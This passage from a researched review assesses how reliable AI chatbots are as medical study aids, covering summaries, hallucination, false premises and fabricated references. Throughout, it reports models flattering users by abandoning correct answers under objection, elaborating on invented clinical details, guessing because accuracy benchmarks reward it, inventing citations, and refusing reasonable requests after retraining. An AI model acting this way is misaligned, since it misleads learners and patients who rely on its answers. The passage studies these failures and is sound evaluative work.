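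The definition of overgeneralisation is also strict. One original text reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of extra heartbeat, and its summary counted as an overgeneralisation because it used "does not". Many readers would see little harm in that. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether other evidence justified the broader claims, so the 65% for ChatGPT-4o is not the share of its summaries that would mislead a student. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls the study careful but advises caution about its conclusions. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, an outside expert says that a deeper analysis of the prompts might have improved or clarified the results.

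### Do newer models do better?

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a retest, but it measures a slightly different problem, which is whether models keep the original level of certainty when they rewrite a sentence. In one example, a radiology report gave COPD as a possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray. A small model, Qwen3, rewrote the sentence to say that COPD was the cause.

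The table shows the study's results for the most capable model tested from each of three companies. The models rewrote scientific findings as newspaper reports and paraphrased sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether the certainty had changed from the original.

| Model | Science: more certain | Science: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
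|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

All three models often changed the certainty of scientific findings, though GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them. They made fewer changes to radiology reports, but most of these made the sentence sound more certain. Belem and colleagues tested only smaller and older models on the task closest to tutoring, simplifying radiology sentences for patients. Those models changed the certainty in 12.5% to 26.8% of cases.

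GPT-5.4-mini's judgments of which sentence sounded more certain are imperfect. They matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did, but the 129 people in the comparison often disagreed with each other.

Students who keep asking for a simpler version may lose more of the original's uncertainty each time. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences once, 20% became more certain than the original. After it had paraphrased its own output five times, 40% were more certain than the original. With scientific findings, the effect did not build up in this way, and most of the change came in the first rewrite.

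Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to use Claude, or to set the "temperature" (which controls how random a model's output is) to zero, now looks doubtful. In Belem and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 strengthened scientific claims about twice as often as GPT-5.4 did, and a temperature of zero made the smaller models distort certainty more. However, asking for accuracy did not backfire this time. Instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty cut the share of distorted newspaper rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%.

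A follow-up study suggests that some models tend to choose sweeping statements. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked people and chatbots how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, and humans 6%. Most people chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", as did DeepSeek-V3.1 in 56% of its responses.

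In the same study, people with at most an undergraduate degree thought findings stated without qualifiers applied more widely than biomedical researchers did, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Many medical students are in the first group, so they may read "XYZ is effective" as a broader claim than the scientists who ran the trial would.

Other results are more encouraging. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes a 2023 competition to rewrite biomedical abstracts in plain language. Judges who did not know who had written each version rated the best AI system's versions as more accurate, on average, than those by biomedical experts. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* describes a November 2025 test in which researchers asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and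 Gemini 3.0 to summarize a long expert consensus on rehabilitation after knee cartilage injuries in up to 300 words. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the summaries were equally good, but it does count against the idea that AI summaries are always worse.

Models can also add material when they summarise. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) examined 1,800 clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that unsupported claims were the main fault in all three models' summaries.

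In all these tests of summarising and rewriting, the model was given the original text. A student who asks "how do beta-blockers work?" usually supplies no text, so the chatbot has no original to follow and the student has nothing to check the answer against. The results may well understate the problem for ordinary tutoring.

### What teachers found when they graded explanations

Teachers have rarely graded chatbot explanations written for learners, and the most relevant study used old models. Jin, Abola and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of generative artificial intelligence Chatbot (ChatGPT)*, wrote questions on topics that new anaesthesia residents (doctors in specialist training) must learn in their first weeks. Two anaesthetists with more than ten years' teaching experience graded the answers from ChatGPT 3.5. Both rated 30 of the 40 short factual answers as comparable to a textbook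 or expert teaching. They gave 22 of the 30 longer explanations this rating for accuracy.

A common mistake was to confuse similar drugs. ChatGPT sometimes gave one muscle relaxant the properties of another, or gave one anaesthetic gas the blood solubility of another. Solubility affects how quickly a patient falls asleep, so a learner would expect the wrong speed. The mistake is hard to spot because the description is correct for a different drug.

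The graders also found that answers were generally longer than necessary and that the extra material sometimes contained errors. Asking a chatbot for an explanation therefore doesn't always reduce a student's cognitive load, because the chatbot may add details the student didn't ask for.

The two teachers agreed no more than chance would predict on the accuracy of the longer explanations. They gave most explanations full marks, so they probably rarely found fault with the same ones. If experienced teachers can't agree on which explanations are flawed, a single grader's verdict is weak evidence. When Jin and colleagues put ten of the worst-scoring questions to ChatGPT 4, four answers improved by at least two points out of six.

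Che and Liu cite a 2025 physiology study by Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, *Performance of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 in Solving Questions*, in which some correct answers about the heart and circulation had incomplete explanations.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT's answers to questions about drug treatment with those of physicians. Three evaluators with different levels of experience assessed 70 pairs of answers. The expert found false information in 39 of ChatGPT's answers and 12 of the physicians'. The evaluators often disagreed about which answers contained errors, but each found several times as many answers with errors from ChatGPT as from the physicians. The answers were for clinical use, so they may have needed more detail than answers for a student would.

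Students learning anatomy may want a picture more than an explanation. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* reports a test in which DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image generator, drew normal hearts and hearts with birth defects. Reviewers judged 80.8% of the 110 images anatomically wrong or invented. Newer generators may do much better, but this result is a reason to check their pictures against an atlas.

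Students can also study well by writing their own explanation and asking a chatbot to mark it, but the chatbot may accept an oversimplified answer. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliably Score Open-Ended Question Assessments* tested GPT-4 on students' accounts of how a drug had caused a patient's symptoms. GPT-4 gave some answers too many marks because it didn't notice that required details were missing, such as the type or location of a receptor. A student who wrote that a beta-blocker "blocks beta receptors" might also get too many marks. The teachers in the study made the same kind of mistake.

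### Textbooks and lecturers simplify too

One defence of chatbots is that teachers have always simplified too. Lecturers use the lock-and-key analogy, and introductory textbooks leave out exceptions. Scientists also overgeneralise. Of the 200 original abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's main test, 54% already had a generalised conclusion, although the rate was much lower in the medical ones. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which people exaggerated about 30% of scientific findings when reporting them in the media.

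This is a good reply to anyone who objects to simplification itself. But a textbook author usually decides what to leave out with the rest of the course in mind. The author can call a beta-blocker selective in the chapter on the heart because the chapter on asthma will return to the subject. Editors and reviewers can then object. A chatbot answers one question, usually without knowing what the student will study next, and no one checks the answer before the student reads it. Che and Liu recommend starting with course textbooks and lecture notes for basic mechanisms, because these match the terms and depth of the course, but using official drug information for safety warnings.

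Lectures get less editing than textbooks, and a lecturer can repeat the same mistake for years. But a lecturer is accountable to the medical school and has to face students who have found a contradiction. A mistake or an outdated treatment in a textbook can stay in print until the next edition. A chatbot has the advantage that a student can immediately ask "When is this not true?" and may get the missing exception. But the student has to suspect that there is one, and the second answer can also be wrong.

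The other difference is that everyone on a course can read the same text. If a lecturer writes on a slide that selective beta-blockers do not affect the lungs, a student who has seen an asthma patient react badly to one can point out the error, and the lecturer can correct the slide for everyone. If a chatbot tells a student the same thing in a private conversation, probably no one else will see it.

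## Why do chatbots produce false statements that sound true?

Suppose a student asks a chatbot, with web search off, which chromosome carries the gene for a very rare syndrome. The training text contained thousands of sentences like "the gene lies on chromosome 7", so the model has learned the wording and that a number comes next. If only one case report gave the right number for this syndrome, the model may have retained almost nothing from that report. It can still complete the sentence, which will sound just as plausible if the number is wrong.

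### Rare facts in familiar wording

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this explanation into mathematics. They considered the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and assumed that the text contained no errors. To write only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell them from equally plausible false ones. The researchers proved that its error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting task. If it would missort 10% of an even mix of true and false statements, at least about 20% of what it writes will be wrong. (The exact formula subtracts two correction terms, which are usually small.)

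Sorting valid statements from errors is easy when there is a pattern to learn, as with spelling and grammar. Birthdays have no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. For facts like these, the expected error rate is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing altogether, much as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed others. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them often.

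Medicine has both kinds of fact. The effect of insulin on potassium follows from physiology, and countless texts describe it. The location of a gene or the dose of a rarely used drug has to be memorised, so the argument applies much better to facts like these. The argument is also about models before the later stages of training, which remove many of the errors.

Real training text contains mistakes as well. Models "heavily rely on unverified training data", the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann told NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where he works. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to the theory, points out that an earlier version counted anything in the source documents as a fact. By that definition, a model is not hallucinating when it repeats a source's recommendation of a treatment that doctors abandoned ten years ago, even though a student would learn something false from it.

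### Why models guess

Later training is supposed to teach models to admit when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is difficult because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing.

Two hypothetical models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer 70 correctly without guessing. On the other 30, one guesses and gets six right, while the other writes "I don't know".

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if an error costs 3 points |
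|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing model | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 52 | 4 |
| Cautious model | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

With no penalty for errors, the guessing model scores higher, although a student would be much safer with the other one. If an error loses L points and a correct answer earns 1, a guess with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p) × L points on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). Any guess is therefore worth making when errors carry no penalty, but a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure if an error loses 1 point, 75% if it loses 3 and 90% if it loses 9.

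Some human exams, including NEET, the entrance exam for Indian medical schools, deduct marks for errors, but most AI tests don't. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential AI tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some credit, but could still score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

Medical tests are a partial exception. *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models* describes Med-HALT, an early test of medical hallucination that deducted marks for wrong answers. HealthBench also deducts points for some errors. But the exam scores that companies and researchers usually quote, such as those on MedQA, count only correct answers.

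Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added experiments to the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions on general subjects. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never declined to answer. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

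The researchers then asked GPT-5-mini to make its best guess every time. Its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%, so about nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong.

This shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not how far those scores have influenced the training of chatbots, which is much harder to establish from outside the companies. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so companies can evidently resist the incentive.

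### Questions that contain a mistake

A student who wrongly believes that insulin moves potassium out of cells will probably ask why it does, rather than whether it does. A good tutor would correct the premise first, but a model may explain the false claim without correcting it, because a "why" question is usually followed by an explanation.

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested how models respond to false premises in clinical cases. They wrote 300 short cases, each with one invented detail, and doctors checked them. The details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. A model failed if it elaborated on the invented detail instead of questioning it. One model failed by describing the non-existent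 Helkand disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

The six models failed in 50% to 82% of cases. Omar and colleagues report that a short warning in the prompt reduced the average failure rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature did not help significantly.

A newer model did no better without the warning. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5, which adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs. A warning reduced the rate to 7.67%. GPT-5 could therefore usually avoid accepting the detail, but didn't do so by default.

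The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes the 2025 experiment as intentional misrepresentation that does not mimic real use. That criticism is fair for hospitals, where doctors rarely order tests that do not exist. Students do mishear names in lectures, but they are more likely to wrongly connect two real things. If the connection is a common misconception, the training text probably contains many corrections of it, so the failure rate may be lower. The rates also count all failures equally. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, object to this kind of counting because an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would have different consequences for a patient.

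### Agreeing with the user

Having the right information doesn't guarantee that a model will use it to correct someone. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When helpfulness backfires*, using drugs that have both a generic and a brand name. Their requests treated the two names as different drugs, much like asking why acetaminophen (paracetamol in the UK) is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. The group's earlier work had found that the models could match such names almost perfectly.

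The researchers made 50 requests to each of five models. They then added permission to refuse and a hint to recall the facts about the drugs.

| Model | Refused the plain request | Refused with permission and the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The fifth model, Llama 3 8B, complied with 47 of the plain requests. With both additions, it often refused without giving the correct reason, and such refusals would be of little use to a student.

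When told only that they could refuse, GPT-4 and GPT-4o turned down more than 60% of requests. The hint is less practical because a confused student doesn't know which fact is at issue and so can't write it.

Chen and colleagues also further trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals. On new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the correct reason in 79% of cases. The retrained GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama with 12. The researchers say the training did not make the models refuse too much. However, refusing this many reasonable requests would be a nuisance in a tutor, though the sample is tiny.

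This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. One likely cause is the stage of training in which developers reward responses that people rate highly, since people may prefer to hear that they are right. Danielle Bitterman, one of Chen's co-authors, said that general-purpose models "tend to prioritise helpfulness over critical thinking" (Euronews, 2025).

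Chen's models are now old, and each request was a single message. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) retested GPT-4o and tested nine newer models in longer conversations. Each model first diagnosed 897 clinical cases and answered 1,000 questions about biomedical research with "yes", "no" or "maybe". It then faced four objections, from mild confusion in the first to open doubt in the last.

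| Model | Kept its diagnosis after the first objection | Kept its diagnosis after all four | Kept its research answer after all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2% | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 38.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2% | 4.7% | 14.3% |

The first objection is the most worrying for tutoring, because "I'm a bit confused" is a normal thing for a student to write. It should lead to a clearer explanation, but in more than half of the cases Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its diagnosis instead.

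These figures count every change of answer as a failure, even a change from wrong to right, which a good tutor should be willing to make. But GPT-5 dropped 88.4% of its correct research answers and only 68.4% of its incorrect ones, so the objections did more harm than good. Kim and colleagues suggest that models defend wrong answers more confidently. Part of the gap may arise simply because the models tended to stick with "maybe", which is hard to argue against and usually wrong in this set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

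Students may also disagree with a chatbot because a consultant or a lecture slide said something different. In EchoBench, a test with medical images, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 46% of its correct answers after a user insisted on a wrong one, and GPT-4.1 reversed 59%. Claims to be a senior doctor were the most effective, according to the review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*. In another study, SycEval, models were particularly likely to abandon correct answers when an objection cited a source, according to a summary by United Nations University. A student who misremembers what a consultant said could therefore lead a chatbot to abandon a correct answer and confirm the mistake.

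### What web search can bring in

Web search should help with the rare syndrome, because the model can look up the chromosome instead of relying on its training. But search also adds new sources of error, since the search engine may return a poor page or an outdated guideline. The model may also misread a good source, for instance by applying an adult dose to a child.

A false statement on a retrieved page can have much the same effect as a false premise in the student's question, because the model works from both. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2026) tested something similar by inserting a single false recommendation into real hospital discharge notes. Models often accepted the false claims, and were more susceptible to them in clinical notes than in social media posts, according to heise online's *Medical False Statements*. Clinical style is normally a reasonable sign of quality,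 but here it made the errors more persuasive. (Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives nine models and more than a million prompts, while *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* gives 20 models and 3.4 million.)

A chatbot can summarise a respectable journal article accurately and still produce a false statement, because the article itself may contain errors. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) cites an analysis which found that almost 17% of quotations in medical publications misrepresent their source in some way. About half of those errors are major. A chatbot that summarises such an article will repeat the error and link to a real paper.

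Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Developers who select models for accuracy still favor a model that answers when its search finds nothing useful.

### Does a confident answer mean a correct one?

Chatbots don't normally show how certain their answers are, as Resnik and Hosseini note, so students have to judge from the wording. This would work if answers sounded confident only when they were likely to be right. Researchers call a model well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of its answers with a stated confidence of 70% are right.

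Evidence suggests that a chatbot's wording is a poor guide to whether its statements are true. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions, using default settings and instructions that stated the penalty for a wrong answer. The models declined more often as the penalty rose. But when the penalty was equivalent to 3 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. A score below zero also means that fewer than 75% of the answers the model gave were right. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, and the models would probably do better on core medical topics.

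Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, measures calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. In mid-2025 this error was above 70% for most models. The questions are meant to make models fail, so this is close to a worst case.

Agreement between separate answers is more informative. In the February experiment, the researchers also had each model answer every question twice and decline if its answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers fell from 71% to 61%, but its wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. A student can do something similar by asking again in a new chat. Matching answers can still be wrong, especially if the model has learned a common misconception.

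### Are newer models better?

Newer models seem to make fewer false statements in ordinary health conversations. GPT-5's hallucination rate on a difficult set of these conversations was 1.6%, about an eighth of the rate for the earlier o3, according to IntuitionLabs' *An Overview of GPT-5 in Biotechnology and Healthcare* (2025). The figure deserves some caution because IntuitionLabs is a software company that repeated it rather than measured it. Kalai and colleagues agree that rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and note that Anthropic has begun to report a "net score", which deducts a point for each wrong answer.

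Progress has been uneven, though. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored a record 57% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a difficult test of knowledge from the research firm Artificial Analysis. But when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten instead of declining, according to the blog Live in the Future, which calls this outcome structurally inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* takes the opposite view, arguing that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can always decline to answer them.

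GPT-5's results of 1.6% in health conversations and 65% in cases with an invented detail are compatible because the tests differ. Every case in the second test contained something false that the model had to detect. Some students' questions also contain mistakes, but nobody has measured how many. Mistakes are probably most common in questions from students who are struggling with a topic, so these students may benefit least from the improvement.

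## Do the references that chatbots give exist?

When a chatbot searches the web, most of the references it gives exist, though many contain mistakes. When it writes references from memory, the share that don't exist depends heavily on the model, and ranged from 8% to 50% in a March 2026 test of three chatbots. An invented reference can make a false explanation look well supported.

### Fabricated and inaccurate references

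An inaccurate reference cites a publication that exists but gets a detail wrong, such as an author's name or the year. A student can usually still find the paper by searching for its title. A fabricated reference cites a publication that doesn't exist, so no search will find it.

Many of the mistakes are in identifiers. Most recent medical papers have a DOI, which is a permanent code that links to the paper's web page, and a PMID, which is the paper's number in PubMed, a free database of biomedical research.

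*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) includes a ChatGPT-3.5 answer with both inaccurate and fabricated references. The answer cited a paper by Telfer and others with the right authors, title and journal, but the wrong year, volume, pages and PMID. It also cited papers by Chen and Kwon that did not exist.

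### How a model assembles a reference from memory

References follow a strict pattern of authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages. A model without web search can reproduce this pattern well, even if it has retained little about any particular paper, and can fill each field with details that often appear in text about the topic.

Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu (2023), in *Learning to Fake It*, asked ChatGPT how the drug haloperidol affects intensive care patients with delirium. It cited a nonexistent paper with a normal title for a trial, "Haloperidol in critically ill patients with delirium: a randomized, placebo-controlled trial". Of the 59 references the researchers checked, 56 named a recognised organisation or an author who had published on a related topic, and all 59 had suitable titles. Many of the invented references also gave a real journal, with a volume and page range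 that belonged to an unrelated article.

A model can also merge several real papers into one. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case from marketing research in which GPT-4.1 apparently did this.

Models should do best with papers that many other texts cite, and most of the evidence fits this expectation. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models without web search for either "recent" or "seminal" references. All ten invented more references when asked for recent ones. Naser also describes a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

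The number of citations is not a reliable guide to whether a chatbot's references are accurate, though. In *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 25 topics in ear, nose and throat medicine. Only the oldest version of ChatGPT made significantly fewer errors on topics whose main guideline had more citations. All 25 guidelines had at least 100 citations, so the study could not show what happens with obscure papers.

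### The first tests

The early results were very poor. In February 2023 Gravel and colleagues put 20 medical questions to ChatGPT-3.5 and found that 41 of the 59 references they checked (69%) were fabricated. They had planned to ask experts how relevant the references were, but dropped this when they couldn't find the first six articles.

Two months later, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had the same model write 30 short medical papers, with 115 references in total. It fabricated 47% of the references, while 46% were real but inaccurate and 7% were real and fully accurate. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, a 2023 paper by Walters and Wilder, lists six early studies, including these two. Across the six studies, the versions of ChatGPT tested fabricated 51% of 732 references.

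Newer models were already fabricating fewer references. Naser reports that in a test by Walters and Wilder, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%.

### Recent tests without web search

In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested three chatbots on 10 March 2026 with web search disabled. They chose ten topics in neurocritical care, which is intensive care for conditions such as strokes and brain injuries. For each topic, they asked each chatbot for ten references from 2020 or later and told it not to invent any. Two specialists then looked up all 300 references without knowing which chatbot had written them.

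| Chatbot | Fabricated | Real but inaccurate | Fully accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8% | 15% | 77% |
| GPT-5.3 | 27% | 42% | 31% |
| Grok-4 | 50% | 23% | 27% |

Each chatbot answered each topic only once, and the quality of the answers varied a lot by topic. Grok-4 made no mistakes on high pressure inside the skull, but invented nine out of ten references on two other topics. Once Seifi and Seyfi accounted for this variation, the difference in fabrication between Grok-4 and GPT-5.3 could have been due to chance. DeepSeek-V3's lead over both was statistically significant.

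*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the most models. In April and July 2026, the researchers gave each model passages from biomedical papers with one reference missing and asked it to supply the reference without web search. Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their references overall.

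Claude Opus 4.8's fabrication rate was low partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. Declining has some merit, since a student is better off with no reference than with a false one. Only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined more than 3% of requests.

Models that were equally good at finding real papers differed greatly in how well they described them.

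| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct, among these papers | Every detail correct, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |

Most of the errors in these references were in the list of authors. The models usually gave the first author correctly and invented the others. This is probably because texts that cite a paper often shorten its author list to the first author and "et al.", so that author's name appears far more often in the training text than the others.

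Topaz and colleagues probably set a harder task than most students would. Of the 69 passages, 50 came from published papers in which the missing reference was fabricated, so some passages may have no real paper that fits. The models also had to supply one specific reference, whereas a student who asks for "some papers on delirium" would accept many.

### Recent tests with web search

The biggest test of an ordinary chatbot with web search available is *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026). In February and March 2026, five medical students each asked ChatGPT-5 the same 70 questions, based on US guidelines for orthopaedics, the treatment of bones and joints. ChatGPT could answer with or without searching, and the researchers did not record when it searched.

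Bernstein and colleagues found that ChatGPT fabricated 195 of the 2,736 references (7.13%). Every detail was correct in 49.34% of them, and only 28 of the 350 answers had a reference list with no errors. The most common errors were in the PMID (37%) and the title (31%), and ChatGPT often blended the titles of similar studies. The researchers checked seven details and counted any discrepancy as an error, so many of the imperfect references would still have led a student to the right paper.

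Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) got better results from several chatbots in *Trust, truth and transparency*. On 20 August 2025 they asked nine models six common questions about surgery, such as the symptoms of appendicitis, and checked 1,249 references. Five models fabricated none: ChatGPT-5 Think, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and two versions of Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. The fabrication rates for the others were 1.9% for ChatGPT-5, 10% for DeepSeek R1, 25% for DeepSeek DeepThink and 34% for Grok 3. Grok 3 gave only about 29 references, so its rate is a rough estimate.

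Sources for these questions were easy to find, and the chatbots could cite web pages as well as papers. ChatGPT-5 cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. Those pages exist, but a student could not use them as evidence in most assignments.

### Why the results differ so much

Pastucha and colleagues compared versions of ChatGPT and Gemini with and without web search. The two versions with search gave more accurate references than the four without, but even the best, ChatGPT-4.1 with search, got only 51% fully right.

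Turning search on also doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will use it to find references. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, Kutluay and Kondil (2026) tested GPT-5.3 with search enabled in March 2026. They asked it how to treat open fractures, in which the broken bone is exposed through a wound, and then for three PubMed references for each step. They could not verify 15 of the 45 references (33%), and only 11 were fully accurate. Eight of those 11 cited the same review article.

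This is slightly worse than the 27% for GPT-5.3 with search disabled, but the comparison is unfair because the topics differ and Kutluay and Kondil counted books and guidelines as unverifiable. They also asked for references only after ChatGPT had written its answer, so it may have filled them in from memory.

The surgical test supports the same conclusion. The four chatbots that gave no references until asked were the only ones that fabricated any. The other five usually cited sources without being asked, probably because they had already retrieved them.

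Chatbots can invent links too. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked more than 50,000 links from ten systems with web search, most of which are now old systems. Between 3% and 13% of each system's links did not open and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These pages probably never existed, although the archive is incomplete. A second test used questions from experts in 32 fields. In healthcare and medicine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave dead links 17.4% of the time, GPT-5.1 7.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.3%. Some of these links were to real pages that had since moved or closed.

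The wording and topic of a request can considerably change how often a chatbot fabricates references. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' test, ChatGPT-3.5 fabricated 66% of its references on inequalities in healthcare, but 34% of those on recent advances. Asking for a fixed number of references may also encourage fabrication, because a model that is asked for ten papers and can recall only four real ones has to make up the other six. Seifi and Seyfi asked for ten recent papers on specialised topics with search disabled, which is close to the worst combination for a model working from memory.

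Researchers classify references differently. Suppose a chatbot cites a real chapter in a surgical textbook that PubMed does not list. Kutluay and Kondil would count the reference as unverifiable. Bernstein and colleagues would count it as fabricated, because their definition includes studies that are not in PubMed. Other researchers would count it as real.

Some studies also count other faults together with fabrication. Sidhu and colleagues count irrelevant sources as "hallucinations". Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, report that GPT-5 fabricated or misrepresented 29 of 88 references in August 2025, but "misrepresented" covers real papers that did not support the chatbot's claim. They checked references for all 44 of its wrong exam answers but only 44 of its 159 right ones, and bad references were more common with wrong answers (50%) than with right ones (15.9%).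 Weighting the two groups by their true sizes reduces the overall rate from 33% to about 23%.

A fabrication rate of zero can also be misleading. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40 citations, but 34 of them mentioned a guideline without enough detail to identify it, and the reviewers could fully verify only three.

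Automatic checks cannot determine whether some references exist. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) checked 35 such references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and four were real, but could not classify the other 15.

### How likely is an invented reference in a list?

Many reference lists can contain a fabrication even when the rate per reference is low. In Bernstein and colleagues' test, ChatGPT-5 typically gave eight references per answer. If each has a 7.13% chance of being fabricated, independently of the others, the chance of at least one fabrication among the eight is 1 − 0.9287⁸, or about 45%. At the 27% rate for GPT-5.3 without search, it would be 92%.

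Reference errors cluster in particular answers. A chatbot is likely to get most of a list right if it has found good sources, but may get most of it wrong if it is working from memory on an obscure topic. In the orthopaedic test, one answer contained seven fabricated references, while at least half contained none.

The share of faultless lists also shows that errors cluster. If errors were independent, only about 0.4% of eight-reference lists (0.4934⁸) would be correct in every detail, and only 1.4% of six-reference lists. In fact, 8% of the lists were faultless.

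Fabricated references tend to cluster, so fewer lists contain one than the simple calculation suggests, but those that do tend to contain more. A student who finds one fabricated reference should therefore be more suspicious of the others in the same list. Based on the published quartiles, the true share of answers with at least one fabrication is between 25% and 50%.

### New papers about old chatbots

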